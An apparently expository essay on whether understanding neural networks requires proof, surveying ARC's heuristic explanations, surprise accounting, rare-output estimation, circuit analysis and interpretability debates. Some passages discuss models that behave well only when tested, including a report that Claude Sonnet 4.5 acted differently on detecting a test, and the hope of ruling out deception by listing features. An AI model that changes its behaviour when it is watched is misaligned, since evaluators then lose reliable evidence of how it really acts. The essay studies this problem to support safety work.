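Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, give an example from computing. SHA-256 is a hash function, a program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. Its output has 256 bits. Does any 256-bit input produce all zeros? If we treat the inputs to each operation inside SHA-256 as independent, every output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a given input produces all zeros with probability $2^{-256}$. There are $2^{256}$ inputs, and the probability that at least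 one of them works is

$$1-\left(1-2^{-256}\right)^{2^{256}}\approx 1-\frac1e\approx 63\%.$$

The program is public and every step of it is simple, but this is still only an estimate.

Another of their examples is a frictionless pool table with 15 balls on its left half, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. After 20 seconds, the probability that most of the balls are on the left is almost exactly 50%. Nobody can track all the collisions exactly, but if we treat the balls as independent, each one soon becomes equally likely to be on either side.

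A defender of the strong version can reasonably say that we don't yet understand why a tenth of π's digits are zeros, since the claim might still be false. The pool table is harder to dismiss because it works like a gas spreading through a room. If we don't understand why gases spread until someone proves it for an exact model of the molecules, then much of physics isn't understood either.

Explanations of neural networks often rely on similar assumptions. In one image network, a unit that responds to curves feeds strongly into a later unit that also responds to curves, and researchers explain the later unit by the earlier one. To prove this explanation, they would have to show that no other unit cancels the signal. They assume no such unit exists because nobody has found one.

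### Estimates that stay open to revision

ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation. It is a formal argument that assumes the parts of a system are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation, and it ends in a best estimate instead of a bound. The basic rule is the presumption of independence:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]\approx\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

For example, suppose a network raises an alarm only when two conditions hold, and each holds on 1% of inputs. Without further information, we estimate that the alarm sounds on 0.01% of inputs. If someone then shows that the second condition holds whenever the first does, the estimate rises to 1%.

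Heuristic explanations lack the certainty of proofs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu illustrate this with prime numbers. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If we treat "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent, we should expect both to be true for infinitely many $x$, as the unproved twin prime conjecture states. But the same reasoning also predicts, with probability 1, that $x$ and $x+1$ are both prime for infinitely many $x$. This is false, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability was calculated by assuming independence, so it accounted for chance but not for an overlooked relation between the numbers.

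Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. It follows roughly the same steps as the cubic proof, but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. According to ARC, its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds.

### Conditions for a consistent estimator

A program can check a formal proof, and everyone can agree on the rules it uses. Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked for a similar program for heuristic arguments. Their heuristic estimator would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best estimate. They proposed six conditions:

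- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and doubling a quantity doubles its estimate.
- Anyone with a proof that a quantity is not negative can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
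- If no argument gives a reason to think that two quantities are related, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that meets all six, and they could state the conditions about irrelevance and independence only informally.

Another natural condition, that every valid argument should improve the estimate, is too strong. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample, in which the quantity to estimate is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\sqrt{102},\ldots,\sqrt{120}$. Before calculating any of them, we can estimate each digit as 4.5 and the sum as 90. The digit for $\sqrt{101}$ is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The true sum is 78, so this correct calculation makes the estimate slightly worse.

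The 2024 paper proposes instead that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Before seeing the next digit, it should not expect the estimate to move in a particular direction. If $\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)$ is the estimate of $Y$ given the arguments $\Pi$, and $\Pi'$ is a smaller set taken from $\Pi$, then

$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\big)=\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi').$$

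A badly designed estimator might meet the first condition by treating questions about its own output as a special case. A stronger condition is that the estimator's estimates of other quantities should not help it predict its error. The paper ends without a formal condition that satisfies its authors.

A selective argument can also give a wrong estimate even when every step is correct. For example, someone could calculate all the positive terms of a long sum and none of the negative ones, which would make the estimate far too high.

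### Counting surprise in bits

The last section left a problem for the graded version, which is that it can't say whether a long proof with a tight bound shows more understanding than a short proof with a loose one. ARC has a way to score heuristic explanations that avoids this problem by measuring both things in the same unit. It is called surprise accounting:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

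An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a coin landing heads has one bit of surprise and ten heads in a row have ten. The first term counts the coincidences the explanation relies on, and replaces the length of a proof. The second measures how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation, and replaces the tightness of the bound. An explanation is better when the sum of the two terms is lower.

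ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE when both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate when at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's top and bottom halves receive the same eight inputs. Each half combines them in pairs through seven AND or OR gates until one value is left, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The question is why the circuit outputs TRUE for every input even though its gates look random.

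1. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could give TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs are as surprising as 256 heads in a row. The total is 256 bits.
2. The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three out of four combinations of inputs. Noticing this costs one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. The surprise left is $256\log_2(1/0.75)\approx 106.25$ bits, which makes 107.25 in total.
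3. The NOT gates follow a pattern. Where an original input passes through a NOT gate in one half, it doesn't in the other, while in all later layers the NOT gates are in the same places in both halves. This makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, with a correlation of −0.125, so the final gate should output TRUE with probability 0.78125. There are 15 pairs of positions that could have broken the pattern, so noticing it costs 15 bits. The total is $16+256\log_2(1/0.78125)\approx 107.17$ bits.
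4. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and the reverse. This costs seven more bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half now turns out to be the exact negation of the top, just as "not $p$ or not $q$" is the negation of "$p$ and $q$". One half is always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. No surprise is left, and the total is 23 bits.

The third step reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the fourth step would not work without it. The pattern of NOT gates takes only a sentence to describe, yet it adds 15 bits because the score measures how unlikely the pattern would be in a random circuit, not the length of its description.

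Unlike the last explanation, the second and third are not proofs, but they still reduce the total by more than half. If the circuit had been a hash function, treating its output as random might have been the best explanation available.

Under surprise accounting, whether a lookup table is a good explanation depends on whether a shorter one exists. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts. Listing them all takes about 1,000 bits, and no explanation is shorter, so on ARC's view the list is good enough. For a network that has learned to multiply, a table of products would be a poor explanation because the general method takes far fewer bits to describe. The brute-force proof about the ten-weight network is poor for the same reason. It relies on 999,000 separate successes, when a few facts about the weights would account for them all.

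### Full understanding and the AlgZoo networks

A lower total surprise is better, and ARC's threshold for full understanding depends on how much selection produced the network. A process that picks one network in eight applies three bits of optimisation, and one that picks one in a thousand applies about ten. By ARC's definition, people fully understand a network, with nothing about its success left to explain, when they have an estimate of its performance whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

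The AlgZoo collection tests this definition on networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Length of list | Weights | Accuracy | Does ARC claim full understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Yes |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

For the ten-weight network, the explanation takes about 40 bits and leaves almost no surprise. The signs of the weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1, account for 14 bits. The network behaves differently in six regions of the input space. In four of them, it matters only which of two coefficients is larger, which takes four bits in total. In the other two regions, the coefficients have to be equal to within about one part in 2,000, which uses the remaining 22 bits.

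ARC's researchers find it plausible that training applied about 40 bits of optimisation, because the network needed those nearly equal coefficients, but they did not measure the amount. Nobody knows how to calculate it precisely for a large network, which is a weakness in the definition. The storage space of the weights gives an upper limit.

The method used for ten weights was close to brute force, because it went through the regions one by one. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so the method would soon need more space than it takes to store the weights. For the 32-weight network, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and they are less sure they fully understand it.

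ARC's researchers also made some progress on the 432-weight network. One of its 16 hidden units approximately tracks the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. These quantities are useful because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy. However, most of the trained network's units have dense connections that they could not untangle, and they had no way to deal with the errors in their approximations. As a result, they could not turn what they knew into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

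They understand part of this network by ordinary standards, but ARC's definition is much more demanding. The result is sobering for anyone who hopes to meet that definition for a language model, which can easily do the same task.

### Competing with random samples

Because full understanding is hard to reach, ARC now concentrates on a lower standard. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on $N$ random inputs and take the mean. The expected squared error of this estimate is the variance of the output divided by $N$. With 10,000 samples, the estimate of the 432-weight network's accuracy would typically be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true value.

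The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that reasoning from a network's structure can always do at least as well for the same computation. For any architecture, there should be an estimator with the following property. Whatever the weights, there is an explanation, not much longer than the weights themselves, that lets the estimator achieve

$$\left(\text{estimate}-\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\right)^2\le\frac{\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]}{N}$$

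in about the time it takes to run the network $N$ times.

This first version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by applying the estimator to a randomly chosen question about the network and requiring the inequality to hold on average over the questions.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which means that it may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has $n$ yes-or-no inputs, and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would suggest an average of about 1, but a mechanistic estimator should answer $100/2^n$, because the tests change its estimate only for those 100 inputs and leave it at 0 for the rest. This counterintuitive rule is meant to protect against a model that behaves well whenever someone tests it. If the network really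 does always output 1, ARC expects that a short explanation of this exists and that the estimator will give the right answer once it has that explanation.

ARC's researchers argue from examples, without a proof, that such an estimator should be able to keep up with sampling. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but it does so 49% of the time, a gap too large to be chance. About 10,000 samples would reveal this. The researchers reason that something must cause the gap. Perhaps several gates reuse the same inputs, in which case an explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only ten of the inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason in that case, but the explanation can identify which inputs matter and the estimator can check the combinations. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a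 personal account by one of the researchers, also acknowledges that they have no clear definition of "mechanistic".

### Wide networks with random weights

ARC published its best evidence for the principle in May 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. They drew the weights at random from a bell curve, as developers do before training. The task is to estimate a network's average output, given its specific weights, when the inputs also follow a bell curve.

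For a single ReLU unit, calculating the average output can be more accurate than sampling it. If $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. The mean of 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

For a whole network, Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, a method that describes the values in each layer by summary statistics called cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second measure how much the values vary and how pairs of them vary together, and higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. They calculate each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's cumulants and the weights, without running the network on any input.

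They proved that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, this is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes that each unit applies a polynomial, which a ReLU is not, so they tested ReLU networks experimentally. For networks 256 units wide, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the methods often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

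The four-layer networks have 327,680 weights each, over 750 times as many as the network in AlgZoo that ARC failed to understand. Their size is not an obstacle because random weights rarely contain structure that the presumption of independence would miss, whereas training adds such structure.

### Estimating rare outputs

Heuristic estimates would be most useful for behaviour too rare to appear in tests. Wu and colleagues also estimated the probability that a random network's output exceeds a high threshold. Their method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, and its estimates were typically within 30% of the true probability, even when that was around one in 570,000. Testers who ran 5,695 samples would almost always see no such outputs.

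The evidence for trained networks is more mixed. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model's most likely next token would be a particular rare one, given random strings of tokens. The models were three small transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton ran each model about four billion times to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

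They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely, tries these more often, and corrects for doing so. If an input is 1,000 times more common in the new sample than in the original distribution, each success on it counts as a thousandth.
- Activation extrapolation fits a simple description to the numbers inside the model and extends it to rare cases. The main version splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and presumes that they are independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real states into over four billion artificial ones.

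Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling on these trained models, but importance sampling, which searches for examples, usually did better than extrapolation, which presumes independence. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling probably fails when examples are too hard to find, and those may be the cases that matter most. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies a newer method, GA-AMLS, to the same task. This method also works on the model's internal state.

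### Whether an estimate can support "never"

A revisable estimate cannot establish that a network never does something. ARC illustrates the benefit of knowing a system's structure with a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it, compared with roughly $10^{18}$ for direct sampling. But if one unusual kind of input makes all three conditions hold, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher. A proof would have excluded this possibility, and an attacker would look for inputs of this kind.

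ARC replies that when a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, there is a reason, which someone could point out to correct the estimate. This is plausible, but the reason may be very hard to find. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would not help. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record structure as it forms, though it has no general method for doing so yet.

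For language models that sample tokens at random, a useful claim of inability is a claim that the behaviour has a small probability. But a heuristic explanation can show, at most, that the behaviour is very unlikely given the relations people have found so far. Anyone who wants a guarantee therefore has good reason to demand a proof. People without a proof can still understand how a system works, even if they are unsure whether they have missed something.

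### From random weights to trained ones

The success with random networks could also be irrelevant to the trained networks people want to understand. ARC compares this success to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so if researchers can make good estimates at the start and update them after each step of training, they will have good estimates at the end. The current method tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve, but training can make some of the more complicated ones important. ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which ones to track.

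Nobody has shown that heuristic explanation works. According to a personal account of ARC's work, there isn't "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and continued failure on simple examples would be a major warning sign. For now, heuristic explanation is no better established for large trained networks than compact proof.

### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC does not require its explanations to be ones that people can follow. Its researchers describe their approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as "interpretability". If an estimator takes an explanation as large as the network and returns a probability, its users have a reason to trust the result but don't see why it is true, just as they wouldn't with a billion-line proof. ARC can reply that its goal is safer AI, which may not require human understanding. But then a successful estimator would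 not show that anyone understands the network.

The case against requiring proof does not depend on such explanations, however. People can follow the arguments about the pool table and the curve detectors, and both seem to give understanding without a proof.

A defender of the strong version could count heuristic explanations as formal analyses, since they also reason mathematically from a system's definition. The criterion would then require either a proof or a formal estimate, and the pool table would no longer be a counterexample. But heuristic explanations lack the kind of agreed rules we have for checking proofs, and nobody has yet found an estimator that meets even the six basic conditions. Until someone does, people have to judge for themselves whether a heuristic explanation has left out something important, which is the kind of judgement the formal criterion was supposed to make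 unnecessary.

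## Explaining a network by its mechanism

Many interpretability researchers use neither proofs nor formal estimates. They think people understand a network when they can say which of its internal parts produce a behaviour, and how. This view is the main rival to the formal criterion and is closer to how people ordinarily talk about understanding machines. A mechanic who understands a car's brakes can name the parts that stop the car and say what would happen if one failed, without proving anything.

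### Circuits and interventions

An explanation of this kind usually names a circuit, the part of the network responsible for the behaviour. One of the best-known circuits lets a transformer continue a repeated pattern. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, explain it with the text A B C A B, after which the model should predict C. The circuit consists of two attention heads (a head is one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer):

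1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position. The position of C now also holds a record that B came just before it.
2. A head in a later layer, working at the final B, looks for a position with such a record of B. It finds C and raises C's score.

Researchers test a circuit by intervening on the network. In ablation, they replace a part's activity with a fixed value, such as zero or its average. In activation patching, they replace it with the values the same part had on a different input. If $M$ measures how well the network does on input $x$, the effect of a set of parts $S$ is

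$$s_S(x)=M\big(f(x)\big)-M\big(f(x)\text{ with the activity of }S\text{ replaced}\big).$$

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if replacing its activity damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers replace the rest of the network's activity. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

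Ablation can also mislead when a network has redundant units. Suppose two units both compute the right answer and the network outputs whichever value is larger. Removing either one doesn't change the output, so anyone who tests the units one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

Causal abstraction is a more demanding test. Researchers write down a simple algorithm and match its steps to the network's internal states. Then they change a state and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. For the hand-made network with ten weights, a candidate algorithm is "store the first number, subtract it from the second, and check the sign", where the units $a$ and $b$ store the first number. On the input 3, 5 the network answers 0, the position of the 3. If $a$ and $b$ are replaced with their values on the input 9, 1, which are 9 and 0, the second step gives $a'=\mathrm{ReLU}(5-9)=0$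 and $b'=\mathrm{ReLU}(-5+9)=4$, and the answer changes to 1. The algorithm gives the same answer, because the stored number is now 9 and the smaller number is the 5 in position 1.

Such a swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer, and it is 100% for a perfect match.

### Many explanations of one network

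An explanation that passes these tests may not be the only one that would. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to try a huge number of candidate explanations, to find out how many would pass. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched this network for explanations in two ways.

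In one search, researchers first looked for circuits by running every possible sub-network by itself and keeping the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate whose output always matched the unit's activity. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

The other search started with algorithms. XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check that the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could stand for the intermediate steps. They found 159 placements with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

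Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less capacity to spare. This effect levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

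These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they differ only in which units carry out the same algorithm. The inputs are 0s and 1s with a little noise, so they form four clusters, and any unit that separates the clusters cleanly can be interpreted as some logic gate. A richer task would give a wrong explanation more chances to fail. But two different algorithms passed perfectly, and anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

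One response is that having several explanations for the same network doesn't matter. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If people only want to predict and control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic view seriously, but they also suggest stricter tests for people who want the one true account, such as requiring a justification for the parts an explanation leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one.

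Multiple explanations are less of a problem for the formal criterion than for mechanistic explanation. Two proofs that a network is right on at least 99% of inputs can use completely different reasoning without contradicting each other, because neither has to be the only way to reach the result. By contrast, someone who says "this is how the network does it" is claiming that theirs is the only correct explanation.

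### When the matching does the work

In the ten-weight network, it is obvious which units store the first number. In a larger network, a quantity like this may be spread over a whole layer. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the layer's activity into a new set of variables. They swap some of these variables and convert the result back into ordinary activity. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which can rotate or reflect the layer's activity but not bend it.

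Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without this restriction. They proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as is true of texts.
- No layer has the same activity for two different inputs.
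- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activity that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because the map can carry out the algorithm itself. Every input produces different activity in the layer, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from that activity and then compute the algorithm's variables. After a swap, the map can convert the new variables into whatever activity makes the rest of the network give the required answer. The match is then perfect even if the network does nothing resembling the algorithm.

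Sutter and colleagues also tested this on language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", where the answer is "Ann". The algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the names come in the order Ann, Ben, Ann or Ann, Ben, Ben. With a powerful non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights, although these models can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a non-linear map with eight layers gave nearly perfect matches from the start. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

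The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In another experiment, on a small network that checks whether pairs of vectors are equal, one algorithm never did better than about 50% with any type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was not powerful enough. That is plausible, but it still means that not every algorithm matches in practice. The random language models, however, matched even though they violate the fifth assumption.

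If researchers allow every map, a perfect match is like a vacuous bound, because it rules nothing out. If they allow only linear maps, the test can distinguish a trained model from a random one, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that they encode some concepts in other ways. A natural compromise is to penalize an explanation for the complexity of its map, much as surprise accounting counts the coincidences an explanation relies on. Researchers who used small trained models to read information out of networks had the same problem years earlier, and Sutter and colleagues note that those researchers never agreed on how to balance accuracy against complexity.

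### Untested inputs and the list of every feature

Even a unique explanation would not establish what the network does on inputs that nobody has tried, because interventions also test only the inputs they are run on. Barez and colleagues mention that parts of the network outside a circuit may handle unusual cases. If so, a circuit that fully explains how a model normally answers questions may not show whether the model will ever lie.

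In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described a way that researchers might reach claims that a network never does something. If researchers could list every feature the network uses (every property of the input that it represents internally), they could check the list for anything that serves deception. Their claim would be about all of the network's features, which are finite in number, and they would not have to go through its inputs.

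The obstacle is superposition. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. For example, two dimensions can hold five directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, it also registers as $\cos 72^\circ\approx 0.31$ on each neighbour and as a negative number on the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and then applying a ReLU removes all these false readings. The arrangement works as long as only one feature is active at a time, but it prevents anyone from finding the features by looking at single dimensions.

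Researchers have tried to recover the list of features with sparse autoencoders, which work like crosscoders but usually on one layer at a time. By 2024, they were extracting features from models with billions of weights. But the lists are incomplete and unstable. Barez and colleagues describe failures such as features that never activate, duplicates, broad features that split into narrower ones or get absorbed by them, and lists that change with the random starting point of training. A list of directions may also miss concepts that a network encodes non-linearly.

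A complete list of a model's features would not prove that the model never deceives anyone, because a combination of harmless-looking features might have the same effect as the feature people were looking for. A proof would also have to bound what the activity not captured by the features can do, and for crosscoders, the bounds on whole models have so far been vacuous. Elhage and colleagues hoped that listing features would be a shortcut to proving that a model never does something. It has not become one, but it is still useful because it gives people hypotheses to test.

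### Checking each step of an explanation

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) try to give mechanistic explanations more formal support by borrowing from abstract interpretation, a method of analysing software that also gave rise to some network verifiers. They treat the explanation as a second program that has the same number of steps as the network but works on readable symbols. One function translates the network's activity into symbols, and another translates them back.

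They propose four tests, which they call axioms. Two compare internal states. Let $t_i(x)$ be the network's activity after its first $i$ steps, $h_i(x)$ the explanation's symbols at the same point, and $\alpha_i$ the translation into symbols. Then for every $i$,

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[\alpha_i(t_i(x))=h_i(x)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon.$$

A similar axiom requires each step of the explanation to be right when it starts from the network's actual state. The other two axioms require the network's final answer to stay the same when researchers replace its first $i$ steps or a single step with the explanation's version. Testing the steps only one at a time isn't enough because errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on half of them.

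Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a two-layer transformer that they had trained on a logic puzzle. Each input is a formula with ten clauses, such as "$p$ or not $q$", and up to five variables. The network has to say whether any choice of true and false values satisfies all the clauses, and it was right on 99.76% of test formulas. Their explanation has three steps:

1. The first layer reads the formula as a list of clauses.
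2. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 hidden units each check whether certain choices of values satisfy the formula. With five variables there are only 32 choices.
3. The output says "satisfiable" if any of these units is strongly active.

The explanation's first step matched the network's internal states on all of the roughly 80,000 test formulas, so the step's error rate is below 0.004% with 95% confidence. But replacing the network's first layer with the explanation's version changed the final answer in up to 4.2% of cases.

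For the second step, they compared two descriptions of the hidden units. The simpler one lists the choices of values that activate each unit, and it got the internal state wrong in up to 31% of cases. A more complicated one, based on decision trees, reduced this to 18%. Yet when the explanation replaced the network's first two steps, the simpler description changed the final answer in only 0.3% of cases, compared with 1.3% for the trees. Someone who looked only at the network's answers would therefore have preferred the description that is less accurate about the internal state.

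The verdict also depends on when two internal states count as the same. Palumbo and colleagues checked an earlier explanation, by Neel Nanda and colleagues, of a transformer that does modular addition. The explanation passed perfectly when states with the same later effects counted as the same. When Palumbo and colleagues instead rounded the states to one decimal place and compared the numbers, the second step failed on every input.

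These tests take little compute, since they only require running the network and the explanation on a test set. They give statistical bounds for formulas drawn from the same distribution as the test set, but they don't prove anything that holds for every formula, and they have all the weaknesses of testing described earlier. They improve on ordinary tests by also checking that the explanation gets the intermediate steps right.

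### Circuits with a proof

The work by Hadad and colleagues that compares a circuit with the full network does provide proofs. Their method starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time. It keeps a removal only if a verifier can prove that the circuit still matches the network to within the chosen tolerance. They compared it with a version that only checks sampled inputs. Each method produced 100 circuits for each set of images:

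| Images | Sampled circuits that stay within tolerance | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 parts | 19.2 parts | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 parts | 15.8 parts | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 parts | 29.6 parts | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 parts | 6.8 parts | 3 minutes |

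All the proved circuits stay within tolerance by construction. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so the sampled circuits often lacked just a few parts. Proving takes longer than sampling, which took less than half a second per circuit. The networks are also small ones from the verification literature, and each proof covers only small changes to particular images.

Hadad and colleagues can also prove that the circuit works whatever values the missing parts could take on nearby inputs, so they don't have to make an arbitrary choice, such as setting those parts to zero or to their averages. Circuits found using zeros or averages met this standard between 33% and 63% of the time.

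But a proof that a circuit matches the network does not show that the circuit is the network's mechanism. Hadad and colleagues illustrate different kinds of minimal circuit with a toy network that has six parts and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The network combines the outputs of all six parts by XOR and always outputs $x_2$. One circuit keeps a single part, which copies $x_2$. Another keeps a part that copies $x_1$ and a part that computes the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combining these also gives $x_2$. Both circuits provably match the network on every input, and removing any part of either would break the match. The proofs cover untested inputs, but they do not solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. The proofs also identify parts without establishing what those parts compute, so people still have to work out how the circuit works.

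### Certified repairs

A more ambitious proposal would make debugging the goal of interpretability. When a model misbehaves, researchers would find the mechanism responsible, change it, and then prove that the change removes the fault and preserves the other behaviour they care about. Each proof would cover only an exactly specified, bounded domain. Similarly, programmers can prove that one routine never writes outside its own memory, or that a repair preserves a property the program already had, even though nobody can prove that a large program will never crash.

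This proposal handles the problem of multiple explanations well because it doesn't require an explanation to be unique. If the network has a second route to the bad behaviour, a search for counterexamples should find it. If no counterexample exists on the domain, it doesn't matter which of several correct descriptions the researchers used. Such a programme needs formal methods because testing can't establish that no second route exists.

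So far, the proposal is a research plan supported by results on small circuits. It would probably require developers to redesign standard attention, which is hard for verifiers to handle. The restriction to bounded domains also excludes open-ended conversations, where people most want to know what a language model will do. In those settings, a certified repair might remove a fault from every input in the specified domain but leave it in place for inputs just outside it.

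### Disagreement about the aim

Researchers also disagree about how much understanding to aim for, and Barez and colleagues describe the two main positions. One, defended by Neel Nanda and others, is a pragmatic approach: work on measurable tasks that are likely to help make future AI safe, using whatever methods succeed. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Researchers found a direction in its internal activity linked to this awareness and suppressed it to see how the model behaved otherwise. They did this without fully explaining how the model recognises tests.

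Leo Gao defends the ambitious aim of reverse-engineering models completely, arguing that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures in future systems. He would start with loose standards, such as circuits that are necessary and sufficient under intervention, and tighten them as methods improve. Barez and colleagues report that current tools fall far short of complete reverse-engineering, and that analysing the largest models in such detail takes substantial resources and is sometimes infeasible. Training models with most of their weights set to zero makes the analysis easier because the resulting circuits are much smaller, but this training is unstable and hard to scale up.

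Nanda's position is compatible with the formal criterion, since someone can think both that understanding requires proof and that safety work often doesn't require understanding. Gao's position is harder to reconcile with his own tests. Ruling out hidden failures means establishing that a model cannot do something, and interventions on sampled inputs don't establish this, however strict the standard. Even if the ambitious programme describes a model completely, someone will still have to derive the limits on what the model can do from that description.

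In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that mechanisms are the right level at which to study AI. They argue that scientists usually study complex systems through their large-scale patterns, and that AI researchers should do the same. Meteorologists, for example, don't track single molecules. The comparison is fair for ordinary behaviour, but large-scale patterns can have rare exceptions, which matter a great deal in a system that attackers will probe.

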